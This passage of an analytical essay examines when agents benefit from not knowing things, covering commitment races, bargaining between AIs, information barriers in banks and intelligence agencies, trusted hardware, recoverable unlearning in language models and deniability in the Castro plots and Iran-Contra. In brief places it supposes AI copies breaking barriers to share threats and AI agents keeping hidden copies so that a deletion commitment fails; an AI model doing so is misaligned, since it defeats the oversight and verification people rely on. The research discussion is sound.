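In a hypothetical game of Chicken, an agent faces a driver who moves first and can predict the agent's policy. The agent expects him to be sensible, so it adopts a policy of always going straight, which should make him swerve. It doesn't occur to the agent that some drivers are reckless and go straight regardless until it sees him going straight.

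An ordinary agent would swerve at once, because −1 is better than −10. A closed-minded updateless agent would keep to its policy and crash. An open-minded one works out what probability it should have given to reckless drivers at the beginning, if it had thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best with that probability. If the probability is c, always going straight is worth 1 × (1 − c) − 10c = 1 − 11c. Swerving is worth −1, because a sensible driver would predict it and go straight, just as a reckless one would. The agent should swerve if c is above 2/11, or about 18 percent, and go straight otherwise.

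This lets an agent correct a policy it chose in ignorance. But a sensible driver who knows how the agent reasons can also exploit it in a new way. He can go straight to make the agent think of reckless drivers, and it may then give way. The proposal's defenders reply that the agent would have chosen to give way from the start if it had known what it knows now. That is a fair defence of the agent's reasoning, but other agents still gain by doing alarming things first, so the race can start again.

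Another proposal is to make an agent updateless about observations but not about computations. It would pay Omega after seeing the coin, but would update on whatever it discovered by thinking. It would therefore never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, which removes the most worrying feature of a commitment race.

The agent would lose in some unusual cases. Omega could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of pi, and ask for money if the digit is odd. An agent that had worked out that the digit was odd would refuse to pay, so it would have a reason not to do the calculation in the first place. That reason applies to only one digit, and before calculating it the agent could commit to paying. A more serious problem is that an agent may be able to work out a rival's commitment by reasoning alone. If it always responds by giving way, the rival can exploit it. It is also unclear whether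 observation and computation are distinct enough for every agent to draw the line between them in the same place.

### Making clashes less destructive

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a post about artificial superintelligence, argues that agents have more time than Kokotajlo fears. An agent can think as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided it commits before it examines the other agent's commitment, for example by simulating that agent in detail.

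In the post's example, two agents share a pie. Without looking at each other's demand, each commits to demanding a certain share and to a limited punishment if the demands overlap. If both demand 51 percent, each first destroys whatever the other takes above 49 percent. It then destroys another half a percent for every percent by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with x percent, where

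x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

which gives x = 47. A small overlap therefore wastes only 6 percent of the pie. By the same rule, two demands for 60 percent would leave each agent with 20 percent, which is a heavy loss but not total ruin.

Commitment still requires some ignorance here. The agents keep themselves from learning each other's demands until they have made their own, like the responders in Copenhagen, but they stay ignorant of only that one fact, and only for a short time.

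Within days, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent seems to gain by making an exception for a rival that committed without considering how the agent would respond. Since the exception didn't influence that rival, giving way to it doesn't encourage others like it. But if agents make this exception, rivals that commit without thinking will win after all. The author still thought that limited punishments could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

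The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, concentrates on making clashes less harmful. One way to do this is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two AIs with incompatible demands would fight a war that each had an even chance of winning, and that would destroy 40% of what they were fighting over. Each could expect to get 30% on average. If they had agreed to settle such clashes with a coin toss, each could expect 50%. The agreement would also have to leave their demands unchanged, because both might demand more if a clash would do less damage.

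DiGiovanni argues that such changes can reduce the damage without shifting bargaining power or requiring agents to agree on what is fair. He adds that AIs may not adopt them, since an AI or the people overseeing it might already have locked in something incompatible. The work is at an early stage. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rest on commitments others can verify only afterwards, and shows that even deciding whether one exists can be computationally hard. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how researchers might test AI models for reasoning that would rule such agreements out.

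### How much learning a race would delay

Commitment races come closest to meeting the three conditions for a general restraint on learning, but they matter mainly between parties of similar power that have not yet made commitments.

Even then, most subjects are fairly safe to study. An agent could learn about chemistry, engineering and its own hardware with little risk of working out what a particular rival has committed to. It could postpone only its detailed thinking about agents that might exploit it, and commit to a cautious policy before it starts that thinking. The policy might be to refuse threats, accept a range of splits as fair and limit any punishment.

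Once an agent commits, the commitment race also no longer gives it a reason to avoid learning. A driver who has thrown out his steering wheel loses nothing by watching the other car, and an AI that has fixed its response to threats can study its rivals as closely as it likes. People who hoped that a commitment race would keep an AI ignorant could therefore end up with an AI that knows a great deal but can't abandon a foolish policy it committed to too early.

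## Can an agent wall off knowledge instead of refusing it?

Committing in advance lets an agent learn freely, but it also fixes how the agent will respond. An agent with several parts can instead use an information barrier, which is a rule or mechanism that keeps knowledge in one part from reaching another. The agent as a whole gathers the information, while the part that negotiates, decides or testifies stays ignorant.

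Suppose the merchant's firm has one department that sells crops and another that insures ships. Knowing which port is safe is worth 1 to the insurers, and the farmer can see how the firm is set up.

| Who learns which port is safe | Selling department earns | Insurance department gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Both departments | 0.3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Only the insurers | 2 | 1 | 3 |

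The firm does best with the barrier, because the farmer only needs the people handling her crop to be ignorant. As with the customs officer's tips, she will trust the sellers as long as she thinks the chance of a leak is below half. But a leak she doesn't suspect would raise the sellers' earnings from 2 to 3. The firm therefore has a motive to let its barrier fail, and she has reason to ask what keeps it in place.

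### Walls in banks and law firms

A bank often learns about a borrower's plans before the public does, and its traders may buy and sell the borrower's shares. As Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber explain in *Know Your Customer* (2026), EU law forbids trading on inside information but lets the bank trade in those shares if effective barriers keep the information from its traders. The law can therefore treat a department as ignorant of something the bank knows. Law firms use similar barriers. When a firm hires a lawyer whose former client it is acting against, it may keep the lawyer away from the case and its files so that colleagues can continue working on it.

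*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned this practice into a rule that a computer can enforce. It groups files by company and competing companies into classes. An analyst may open a company's file only if they have already opened files on that company, or have opened nothing on any company in its class.

Suppose a firm holds files on one bank and two oil companies.

| What the analyst has read | Bank A | Oil company A | Oil company B |
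|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Oil company A | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Oil company A and Bank A | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

A new analyst can start anywhere. If they had chosen oil company B first, the computer would have refused them oil company A instead.

A rule about reading isn't enough, because an analyst who has read about oil company A could copy a fact into the bank's file, where a colleague who works on oil company B might see it. So Brewer and Nash forbid analysts to write in one company's files while they can read another company's confidential files. An analyst who has read about both a bank and an oil company therefore can't write in either's files. In *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992), Kessler found this rule very restrictive and proposed extra walls that adapt as information moves.

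Brewer and Nash let everyone read data that hides which company it describes. They assume that a firm can disguise the data well enough, but a reader might be able to work out what is missing, as with Watson's genome.

They also prove that if a class contains five competing companies, the firm needs at least five analysts to read all the files. It may need more, since all five might choose the same oil company and leave nobody free to read about its rival. But the analysts can still know everything between them, so the barrier makes the firm's knowledge more expensive without limiting it.

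### How often walls leak

Outsiders can't observe what a bank's departments tell each other, so Haselmann and colleagues searched the banks' trades for signs of leaks. They combined German loan records with about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events, such as profit warnings and takeovers, between 2012 and 2017.

A bank that chose at random whether to buy or sell before an event, and again afterwards, would get both trades right 25 percent of the time. The banks did so 25.7 percent of the time overall. But when an unscheduled announcement moved a company's share price by more than 2 percent, its main lenders were 6.2 percentage points more likely to trade in the right direction. Expertise probably doesn't explain this, because the advantage disappeared when the lending relationship ended.

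As a rough estimate, if traders who received a leak always traded correctly and the others did so 25 percent of the time, leaks in about 8 percent of cases would produce the increase. If traders who received a leak sometimes misused it or held back, leaks would have to be more common.

Some information may cross the wall without anyone passing it on. Banking rules require a central risk team that sees both lending and trading. Suppose the lenders learn that a company will soon announce excellent results, and the traders are betting against its shares. The risk team may lower the traders' limit without saying why, and the traders may guess the reason. Haselmann and colleagues find that banks tend to close such positions before surprise news, though direct conversations between lenders and traders could also explain this.

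Other leaks look deliberate. The banks built profitable positions in their borrowers' shares through many small trades, and their advantage disappeared when prices changed by more than 10 percent, which supervisors would probably examine.

This evidence is indirect. Haselmann and colleagues also cite a contrary 2012 study by Griffin and others, which found little sign that investment banks advising on takeovers passed information to their clients or used it in their market making.

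Other traders seem to suspect leaks. When they know which bank they are dealing with, they give it worse prices for shares in companies it lends to, but not for other shares. A bank can therefore lose money because of this suspicion, even when no information has leaked to its traders.

### Clean rooms and need-to-know

Clean-room engineering uses a barrier to show that nobody copied a competitor's work. It usually goes like this:

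1. One team studies the competitor's product and works out what it does.
2. The team writes a specification that describes this behaviour but leaves out the original code.
3. A reviewer, often a lawyer, checks that none of the code has slipped in.
4. A second team, which has never seen the code, builds a new product from the specification.

In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used this method to make a compatible version of the basic software built into IBM's personal computer. If parts of the two programs were alike, its programmers could testify that they had never seen IBM's code. This helps against a copyright claim, which requires copying, but not against a patent claim, because a company can infringe a patent without copying anything. The company still has to study the competitor's product thoroughly, because the second team can build only what the first team has described.

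Governments use need-to-know rules mainly to limit what a spy, a careless official or a prisoner could give away. In the military system that Brewer and Nash compare with their own, each document has a level of secrecy and one or more subject categories. People may read it only if their clearance is high enough and their duties cover those categories. For example, an official cleared for secrets about submarines might not be allowed to read equally secret files about satellites.

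The 9/11 Commission criticised this system for assuming that someone can decide beforehand who will need which information. It found that the government held a vast amount of information but was poor at using it. Sometimes an agency could have got a useful fact by asking but didn't ask. At other times the fact went only to a restricted group, or someone asked for it and was refused.

The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) learned of two of the 9/11 hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, more than a year before the attacks. The 9/11 Commission describes a meeting in June 2001 at which analysts showed Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) agents surveillance photographs, including one of Mihdhar. A CIA analyst in the room knew that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. He didn't mention either fact, and later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions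 about CIA information. An FBI analyst held back intelligence reports because they carried a warning against sharing them with criminal investigators. Mihdhar got a new visa two days later and flew to New York on July 4.

In August, the FBI began looking for him. An experienced criminal investigator wanted to help, but the same FBI analyst told him that "the wall" between intelligence and criminal work prevented it. She had misunderstood the rules, which allowed him to join the search. The FBI gave the job to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. The commission thought a larger search might have found the two men, though it would also have needed luck.

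The barriers weren't the only cause. One CIA official who reviewed the records concentrated on Malaysia and never checked whether the men were in the United States. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a staff study for the commission rejected an attorney general's attempt to blame the failure to share information on Justice Department memoranda from 1995, calling it an oversimplification.

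A barrier can therefore fail by blocking too much as well as by leaking. People who fear punishment for sharing, and expect none for keeping quiet, may withhold more than the barrier requires. People also can't ask for a fact they've never heard of. The commission recommended separating the content of a report from the secret sources behind it, so that more people could read the content and ask for details if they needed them.

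### Dividing an AI into copies

An operator can divide an AI system more cleanly than a bank can divide its staff. The operator can run many copies of the same model, give each copy different documents, and delete what a copy has read once it finishes its task. One copy could study ports while another negotiated with the farmer, and the two would never need to exchange messages.

But every copy has whatever the model learned in training, so the operator can separate only what the copies read afterwards. A copy may also infer something from its instructions, as the traders may from a lowered limit. A coordinating program that sees everything and tells each copy what to do is in the same position as the bank's risk team.

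Copies that share a goal may also want to break the rule. Suppose the shopkeeper has a secretary open her post and throw away any threats. If the racketeer commits himself to a threat anyway, the secretary learns that he will do 8 worth of damage unless someone pays him 3. Telling the shopkeeper would save her 5. A racketeer who expects the secretary to tell her will make the threat. The barrier protects the shopkeeper only if the secretary can't pass the message on, or has committed not to even when it would help.

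Deleting information is also hard to prove to an outsider. In a simple test, a verifier sends a device enough random data to fill its memory, then asks for the data back. The device can't store all of it and still have room for anything else. But another machine could store the random data for it. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) write in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that most earlier software-based methods therefore assume the device can't get outside help. They designed three tests that work even with such help, provided communication with the helper is relatively slow.

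Even a perfect test of this kind shows only that one device is now empty, and the device could have sent a copy elsewhere before the test. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses how forgetting could work as a commitment, and warns that AI agents could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents this.

### Inspecting an invention and forgetting it

A trusted execution environment is designed to prevent this by controlling what leaves the machine. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the computer's other programs can't access. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains how a remote user can check such an environment through remote attestation. The hardware signs a report on the state of the machine and the protected program, using a key derived from a secret inside the machine. The user can verify from this report that the expected program is running on genuine hardware. If that program always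 deletes what it reads and has no way to send it out, the user has good evidence that the information will disappear.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, apply this to the sale of inventions. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once they have seen it, they can use it without paying. An inventor who expects this reveals nothing. The proposed solution has four steps:

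1. The inventor and the investor each send an AI agent into the protected environment. The investor's agent has a spending limit.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the environment releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
4. If either refuses, the environment deletes the whole session.

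Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 60 if the inventor develops it alone. Without the protected environment, the inventor keeps the idea and gets 60, and the investor gets nothing. With the environment, Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents split the extra 40 equally, so the inventor gets 80 and the investor gets 20. The investor gains because their agent can evaluate the invention and then reliably forget it, whereas an agent that never learned about the invention would have earned them nothing.

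The hardware protects only secrets below a certain value. Suppose a dishonest hardware provider has a 50 percent chance of being caught, in which case it would gain nothing from the theft and pay a penalty of 10. It would gain on average by stealing any secret worth more than 10. Splitting the secret so that three providers would have to collude makes theft less attractive. If each has an independent 50 percent chance of exposing the theft, it goes undetected only one time in eight. Each provider's expected penalty is then 7/8 × 10 = 8.75, and its expected share is a third of one-eighth of the secret's value, or 1/24, so the providers gain by stealing only if the secret is worth more than 210. An inventor with a more valuable idea would reveal only part of it.

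Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware has weaknesses. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one widely available system, lists several attacks published between 2024 and 2026, including low-cost ones that use a device placed between the processor and its memory. An outsider therefore needs to know who has physical access to the machine. To defend against such attacks, *TEE Anchor* proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the hardware's report.

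The other side also has to respond sensibly to the evidence. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent answering an investor's questions. Another model scored how much each agent revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the agent was told about its environment | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not protected | 0.30 |
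| It was protected | 0.45 |
| It was protected, and a check confirmed this | 0.47 |
| It was protected, but the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check. After a successful one, seven revealed more and three revealed less. In the theory, an agent that trusted the environment would reveal everything, so the successful check had little effect on average. The environment and the checks were simulated, and the models may have had other reasons to withhold information, but a sound barrier can still fail to persuade the other side to cooperate.

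### Making a trained model forget

Deleting a document is easier than removing something a model learned from it in training. Researchers call attempts to remove such knowledge without retraining the whole model "unlearning". The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that selective forgetting is possible, but most methods sacrifice some practicality, completeness or robustness.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained a model on the personal details of 400 invented people, then used five methods to make it forget some of them. One method hid the information without erasing it. The model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense afterwards, but an auditor with full access to the model could still recover up to 97 percent of the supposedly forgotten postcodes.

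Outsiders may not need that kind of access to recover unlearned knowledge. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested four unlearning methods on a small language model that had learned about fictional authors. Several scored well on standard tests of forgetting. But when another AI asked questions designed to extract the information, 73 to 84 percent of the answers revealed some of it, compared with 87.5 percent before unlearning. Ordinary questions in seven other languages recovered only about 3 percent. The test covered 40 questions about two authors, and human reviewers agreed with the automated scoring in only seven of ten cases they checked.

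*A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) also found that knowledge a model seemed to have forgotten could often be recovered over a longer conversation. Stronger unlearning made recovery harder, but often by making the model's behaviour rigid.

An AI that wants to prove its ignorance should use a copy that never received the information, because people have little reason to trust an AI's claim that it was trained to forget. The training data that all the copies share must also exclude the information.

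### More knowledge in total

A barrier between its parts usually lets an organization or agent gather more knowledge than refusal would. The bank can learn its borrowers' plans without giving up trading, and the inventor can share a secret with an agent that would otherwise never have seen it. The main drawback is that nobody may be able to combine facts held in different parts.

In the earlier example, an agent faced 1,000 questions. It could identify 20 with harmful answers, but another answer would lose it 2,000 and could be almost anywhere, so its best policy was to learn nothing. If the answers do harm only when they reach the part of the agent that makes decisions, a separate copy of the agent can read all 1,000 and pass on only the 979 useful ones. The agent then gets 979 instead of 0.

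If each harmful answer leaked with probability q, the agent would get 979 − 2,200q on average. At the 8 percent estimated for the German banks, that is 803. The barrier is worth having as long as q is below about 44 percent. But when the harm comes from other people's reactions, q has to be the probability they assign to a leak. If they assume that anything one copy reads will reach the others, the agent suffers the harm even if its barrier never leaks.

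## Do states and companies that value deniability gather less information?

An information barrier can also separate a leader from the people who carry out the leader's policies. If they do something illegal or embarrassing, the leader can truthfully say that nobody told him. This is one form of plausible deniability, which lets a leader or organisation credibly deny knowledge of, or responsibility for, an act. The United States government has used plausible deniability for decades while running one of the world's largest intelligence systems. To see whether deniability reduces what an organisation learns, we need to know who stays ignorant, and of what.

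### Hiding the government's part

The idea of deniability appears in NSC 10/2, a directive that President Truman's National Security Council issued on June 18, 1948. It told the CIA to conduct covert operations, such as propaganda, sabotage and help for resistance movements. According to the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the directive required officials to plan these operations so that outsiders could not see the government's part in them and so that, if one came to light, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for it.

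The directive was meant to keep foreign governments and the public ignorant, and it didn't require anyone in charge to know less. The definition also excluded espionage, so it covered the government's other actions abroad but not its intelligence gathering.

In 1975, a Senate committee under Frank Church investigated CIA plots to kill foreign leaders. Its *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* explains that deniability, a doctrine meant to protect the country, had by the 1960s grown to hide the decisions of the president and his senior staff. Subordinates who wanted their superiors to be able to deny an operation did not tell them everything about it. They also spoke in euphemisms, and review committees acted as "circuit breakers" that spared the president from considering covert operations himself.

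### The plots against Castro

Between 1960 and 1965, CIA officials tried several times to have Fidel Castro killed. One plot used American gangsters, and another used a Cuban contact code-named AM/LASH. The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* describes what officials kept from their superiors.

| Who | What they did not learn |
|---|---|
| John McCone, who became head of the CIA in 1961 | That the gangster plot continued after he took over. He heard of it in August 1963, in terms suggesting that it had ended before his time. |
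| The Special Group (Augmented), which reviewed covert operations in Cuba | That the plots existed, although it demanded detailed plans for every operation |
| Robert Kennedy, the attorney general | That the gangster plot was still active. In May 1962, CIA officials told him it was over. |
| Dean Rusk, the secretary of state | That AM/LASH was part of an assassination effort. He asked, and the CIA's Richard Helms denied it. |
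| President Johnson | Apparently, that the AM/LASH operation had continued until 1965. Helms told him only about earlier plots. |

Most of these people did not choose to be ignorant. Rusk asked a direct question and got a false answer. Helms told the committee that he and his colleagues felt they had been "hired out to keep those things out of" the Oval Office. Other explanations contradicted one another. William Harvey, who ran the gangster plot for a time, said that April 1962 was too early to tell McCone and August 1962 was too late, because by then Harvey had decided to end the plot.

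An episode from May 1961 looks more like a choice not to know. Kennedy and the director of the FBI received documents that linked the CIA to the gangster Sam Giancana and mentioned "dirty business". The committee found no evidence that either man asked what the business was, and thought both should have.

The CIA had plenty of information about Cuba. Its analysts warned in intelligence estimates that Castro's successors might be worse, but the officials who were supposed to weigh that warning did not know about the plots to kill him. The secrecy also hid a misunderstanding between McCone, who thought that phrases such as "dispose of Castro" meant overthrowing his government, and Helms, who took them as permission to kill him.

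The committee could not establish whether any president had authorised the plots against Castro. The evidence was consistent with officials never having asked for permission, but also with their having hidden a president's approval. Deniability, when it works, leaves investigators with this kind of doubt, so it is hard to say how often leaders have really been ignorant.

### What Poindexter kept from Reagan

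In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, and officials diverted some of the proceeds to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, approved the diversion in February 1986. He told Congress the following year that he had made "a very deliberate decision not to ask the President", as Time's *Passing The Buck* quotes him, in order to give Reagan "some future deniability".

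Poindexter says he withheld one narrow fact from Reagan, that money from the arms sales to Iran was paying for support to the contras. Reagan knew about the sales, and the Los Angeles Times' *The Iran-Contra Hearings* (1987) notes that he had approved the Iranian initiative in a formal finding in January 1986. He also wanted the contras to have support.

This arrangement also depended on nobody asking. In a transcript published by Brown University, Poindexter says he would very likely have told Reagan about the diversion if Reagan had asked. According to a press summary held by the Reagan Library (2025), Poindexter had also kept the diversion from other senior officials. In his final conversation with the president, the attorney general and the White House chief of staff in November 1986, none of them asked what he knew.

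We can't be sure that Poindexter's account is true. According to the independent counsel's report, only he could give direct evidence on whether Reagan knew. His subordinate Oliver North had destroyed many records. North testified that he believed the president had authorised the diversion.

If Poindexter was telling the truth, Reagan's ignorance did not protect him very well. Lee Hamilton, who chaired the House investigating committee, argued that this ignorance had led Reagan to make many false statements after the affair became public. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Members Scold Poindexter* quotes Hamilton as saying that if the president did not know, "he should have known." The Los Angeles Times' *Text of Hamilton View* (1987) reports that he also complained that Poindexter had taken an important decision away from the president.

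A simple example shows when a leader might gain from this kind of ignorance. Suppose a secret operation is worth 4 to a president, and the public has an even chance of finding out. If it does, he loses 10 for an operation he knew about and 6 for one he didn't.

- If he stays ignorant and the operation goes ahead, he can expect 4 − 3 = 1.
- If he learns of it and allows it, he can expect 4 − 5 = −1.
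- If he learns of it and stops it, he gets 0.

The president does best by not knowing. But if the public blames an ignorant president almost as much as one who knew, so that he loses 9, ignorance is worth 4 − 4.5 = −0.5, and he should find out and stop the operation. Deniability therefore helps a leader only when he would want the act to go ahead, trusts his subordinates to choose such acts well, and expects people to judge him by what he knew.

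### The same government's appetite for information

Some leaders avoided particular facts, but the government as a whole kept collecting information. Most US intelligence spending is divided between the National Intelligence Program, which funds the CIA, the National Security Agency and other agencies that serve national policymakers, and the Military Intelligence Program, which supports military operations.

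| Financial year | National programme | Military programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | $27.9 billion | $99.6 billion |
| 2024 | $76.5 billion | $29.8 billion | $106.3 billion |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | $27.8 billion | $101.1 billion |
| 2026 | $78.1 billion | $30.9 billion | $109.0 billion |
| 2027 (requested) | $81.9 billion | $50.0 billion | $131.9 billion |

The national figures for 2023 to 2026 come from ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*, and the military figures for those years come from its *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. The Department of War released its 2026 total on October 30, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the national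 request for 2027 in *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), and the Department of War published the military request in *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*.

Spending is a rough measure of how much a government learns, because budgets also rise with wages and the price of satellites. A more direct measure is the number of people targeted under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. ODNI reports that this number rose in 2025.

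None of these figures measures what the government would collect if nobody valued deniability, and they come from forty years after Iran-Contra. But even if Reagan did not know about the diversion, his ignorance probably did not reduce collection much at the time. North and Poindexter knew about it, so the government had the information.

### Patents that engineers do not read

A company often gains less by keeping only its managers ignorant than by keeping all its employees ignorant, because American courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as known to the company. The company may therefore prefer that no employee learn a risky fact.

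Patents are the standard example. A company can infringe a patent without knowing it exists, but courts can award up to three times the normal damages, usually when the infringement was wilful. *Ignoring Patents* (2008), by the law professor Mark Lemley, describes how companies and their lawyers tell engineers not to read patents, in case doing so makes the company a wilful infringer.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new product infringes a certain patent, and that ordinary damages would be 10. If nobody at the company has read the patent, the expected loss is 1. Engineers who read it may notice the problem and change the design. But if they fail to do so, and a court triples the damages, the company pays 30. If they catch the problem with probability s, the expected loss is

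0.1 × (1 − s) × 30 = 3(1 − s).

Reading the patent therefore reduces the expected loss only if they would catch the problem more than two-thirds of the time.

The calculation exaggerates the danger of reading a patent, because courts don't have to triple the damages. In *Halo v. Pulse* (2016), the Supreme Court reserved higher damages for egregious conduct, and Justice Breyer added in a separate opinion that merely knowing about a patent was not enough. The calculation also leaves out anything useful the engineers might learn from the patent. Still, a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise them not to read it.

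The law limits how far a company can protect itself by not knowing. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court considered the conduct of Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech. Pentalpha bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and reported no problem.

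SEB accused Pentalpha of inducing others to infringe the patent by supplying fryers for sale in the United States. This kind of claim requires knowledge that the sales would infringe, and Pentalpha said it had not known about the patent. The Court ruled against it by eight votes to one, because wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they meet both parts of this test:

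1. They believe there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. They deliberately act to avoid learning of that fact.

Carelessness about a risk does not amount to wilful blindness, and neither does failing to investigate it. A general rule against reading patents is therefore harder to treat as wilful blindness than Pentalpha's silence towards its lawyer, because engineers who follow the rule may not suspect that any particular patent applies.

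Pentalpha's behaviour illustrates a local exception. The company took a competitor's machine apart to learn how it worked, and the only thing it avoided learning was whether anyone had patented the machine in the United States.

### Meta and its research on young users

A company may also collect a lot of data but avoid finding out what it shows. In September 2025, *The Washington Post* reported that four current and former Meta employees had given documents to Congress and alleged that the company had suppressed research on the dangers its virtual reality products posed to children. By their account, company lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes veto such research after another employee leaked internal studies in 2021. Two researchers also said that a teenager they interviewed in Germany told them adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. They said their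 superior later ordered them to delete the recording and their notes.

Meta denied suppressing research. A spokeswoman said the employees had combined a few examples to fit a false narrative. She said that since the start of 2022 the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division, including studies on young people's safety and well-being.

That November, Reuters reported on court filings by American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies. According to the filings, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a 2020 study said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. The districts allege that Meta ended the project and did not publish the result. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

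If Meta hid findings it already had, it kept the public ignorant but knew as much as before. Stopping studies or deleting notes because of what they might reveal would have limited the company's own knowledge too. These allegations come from one side's filings in a lawsuit, and companies sometimes have good reasons to end a study.

Meta has collected a lot of information about its users. It reported that an average of 3.54 billion people a day used at least one of its services in September 2025. It also receives information from other businesses. Consumer Reports examined the Facebook data of 709 volunteers in 2024 and found that an average of 2,230 companies had sent Facebook data about each of them. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but the average gives some idea of the scale.

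Whether or not the allegations are true, a company could have the data needed to detect a harm and still not know about it because nobody had analyzed the data. An AI would find it harder to stay ignorant in this way if it made such inferences without being asked, as the language models did with the unnamed cities.

### Choosing not to know about harm to others

Courts and voters may punish a company or a president for knowing about a harm. But people also avoid such knowledge when they face no formal penalty. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang tested this in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007). One participant, called the dictator, chose between two ways to divide money. The other had to accept the result, unlike the responder in the Cologne bargaining game, who could refuse.

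Option A gave the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, while option B gave them $5 each. When everyone knew these payoffs, 14 of the 19 dictators (74 percent) chose the equal split.

In another version, dictators knew their own payoffs but not the recipient's. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped between the two options, in which case option A was better for both players. The dictator could find out for free by clicking a button. Fourteen of 32 dictators, or 44 percent, didn't click. When the payoffs were the same as in the original game, only 6 of 16 dictators chose the equal split.

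Only 26 percent of dictators took the $6 in the first version, which suggests that some of those who avoided the information would have acted differently if they had known it. The groups were too small to estimate how many. A dictator who would take the $6 regardless has no use for the information, so not clicking would be sensible.

In *Inconvenient Truths* (2014), Joël van der Weele varied the payoffs in a similar game and found that more dictators stayed ignorant when being kind would cost them more. We would expect this if they were looking for an excuse, since the excuse then saves them more money.

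*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), by Linh Vu and colleagues, provides the best overall estimate, combining 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this kind. About 40 percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. People behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

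Excuses probably do not explain all of the 40 percent, since some people may not have paid attention or cared. People who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more generous than those given the information automatically, which suggests that people who already cared about the recipient were more willing to find out.

These dictators most likely benefited by keeping the extra dollar while still thinking well of themselves. Unlike the merchant or the responder in Copenhagen, they did not gain by changing what somebody else would do, because the recipient had no decision to make. An AI would have the dictators' motive only if its training had given it something like a self-image to protect, or taught it to imitate people who have one.

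### From organisations to an AI

In these cases, people avoided a few facts without losing their general interest in information, which suggests that a capable AI with similar reasons for ignorance would do the same.

But an organisation contains many agents. If Poindexter was telling the truth, he took the blame so that Reagan could avoid it, which was possible only because they had separate reputations and faced separate legal risks. Similarly, a bank's departments can share a profit, but an official who knows too much may be the only one who goes to prison. An AI acting alone has no subordinate to take the blame for it. However, its developer or user might want the AI to take the blame for them, and might prefer not to hear everything it knows.

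The examples are also a poor sample. We know about the Castro plots and Iran-Contra because the secrets came out, and successful deniability may leave no evidence. Both examples come from the United States, which is rich and powerful and has held an unusual number of public investigations. A company with a small research budget might give up much more of its research in response to legal risk. Measuring the effect properly would require comparing similar organisations under different rules and tracking what information each stopped collecting.

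Changes in the law can alter what organisations prefer not to know. In 1974, Congress barred the CIA from spending money on covert operations abroad unless the president found that each one was important to national security. This made it harder for a president to claim ignorance of an operation, but the rule did not apply to operations meant only to gather intelligence. In 2003, the Federal Trade Commission proposed making it harder to prove wilful infringement of a patent, partly because companies had said they avoided reading competitors' patents. A patent's owner would have had to prove either deliberate copying or that it had given the company written notice, so engineers could have read patents with less legal risk.

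Courts could instead decide that a company knows whatever its AI has read. A company that now tells its engineers not to read patents would then have the same reason to keep patents out of its AI's training data. The AI would know less about patents because of its owner's legal risk, whatever the AI's goals were, but it could still learn engineering from textbooks, journals and the products themselves.

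## What do present AI systems do when information is within reach?

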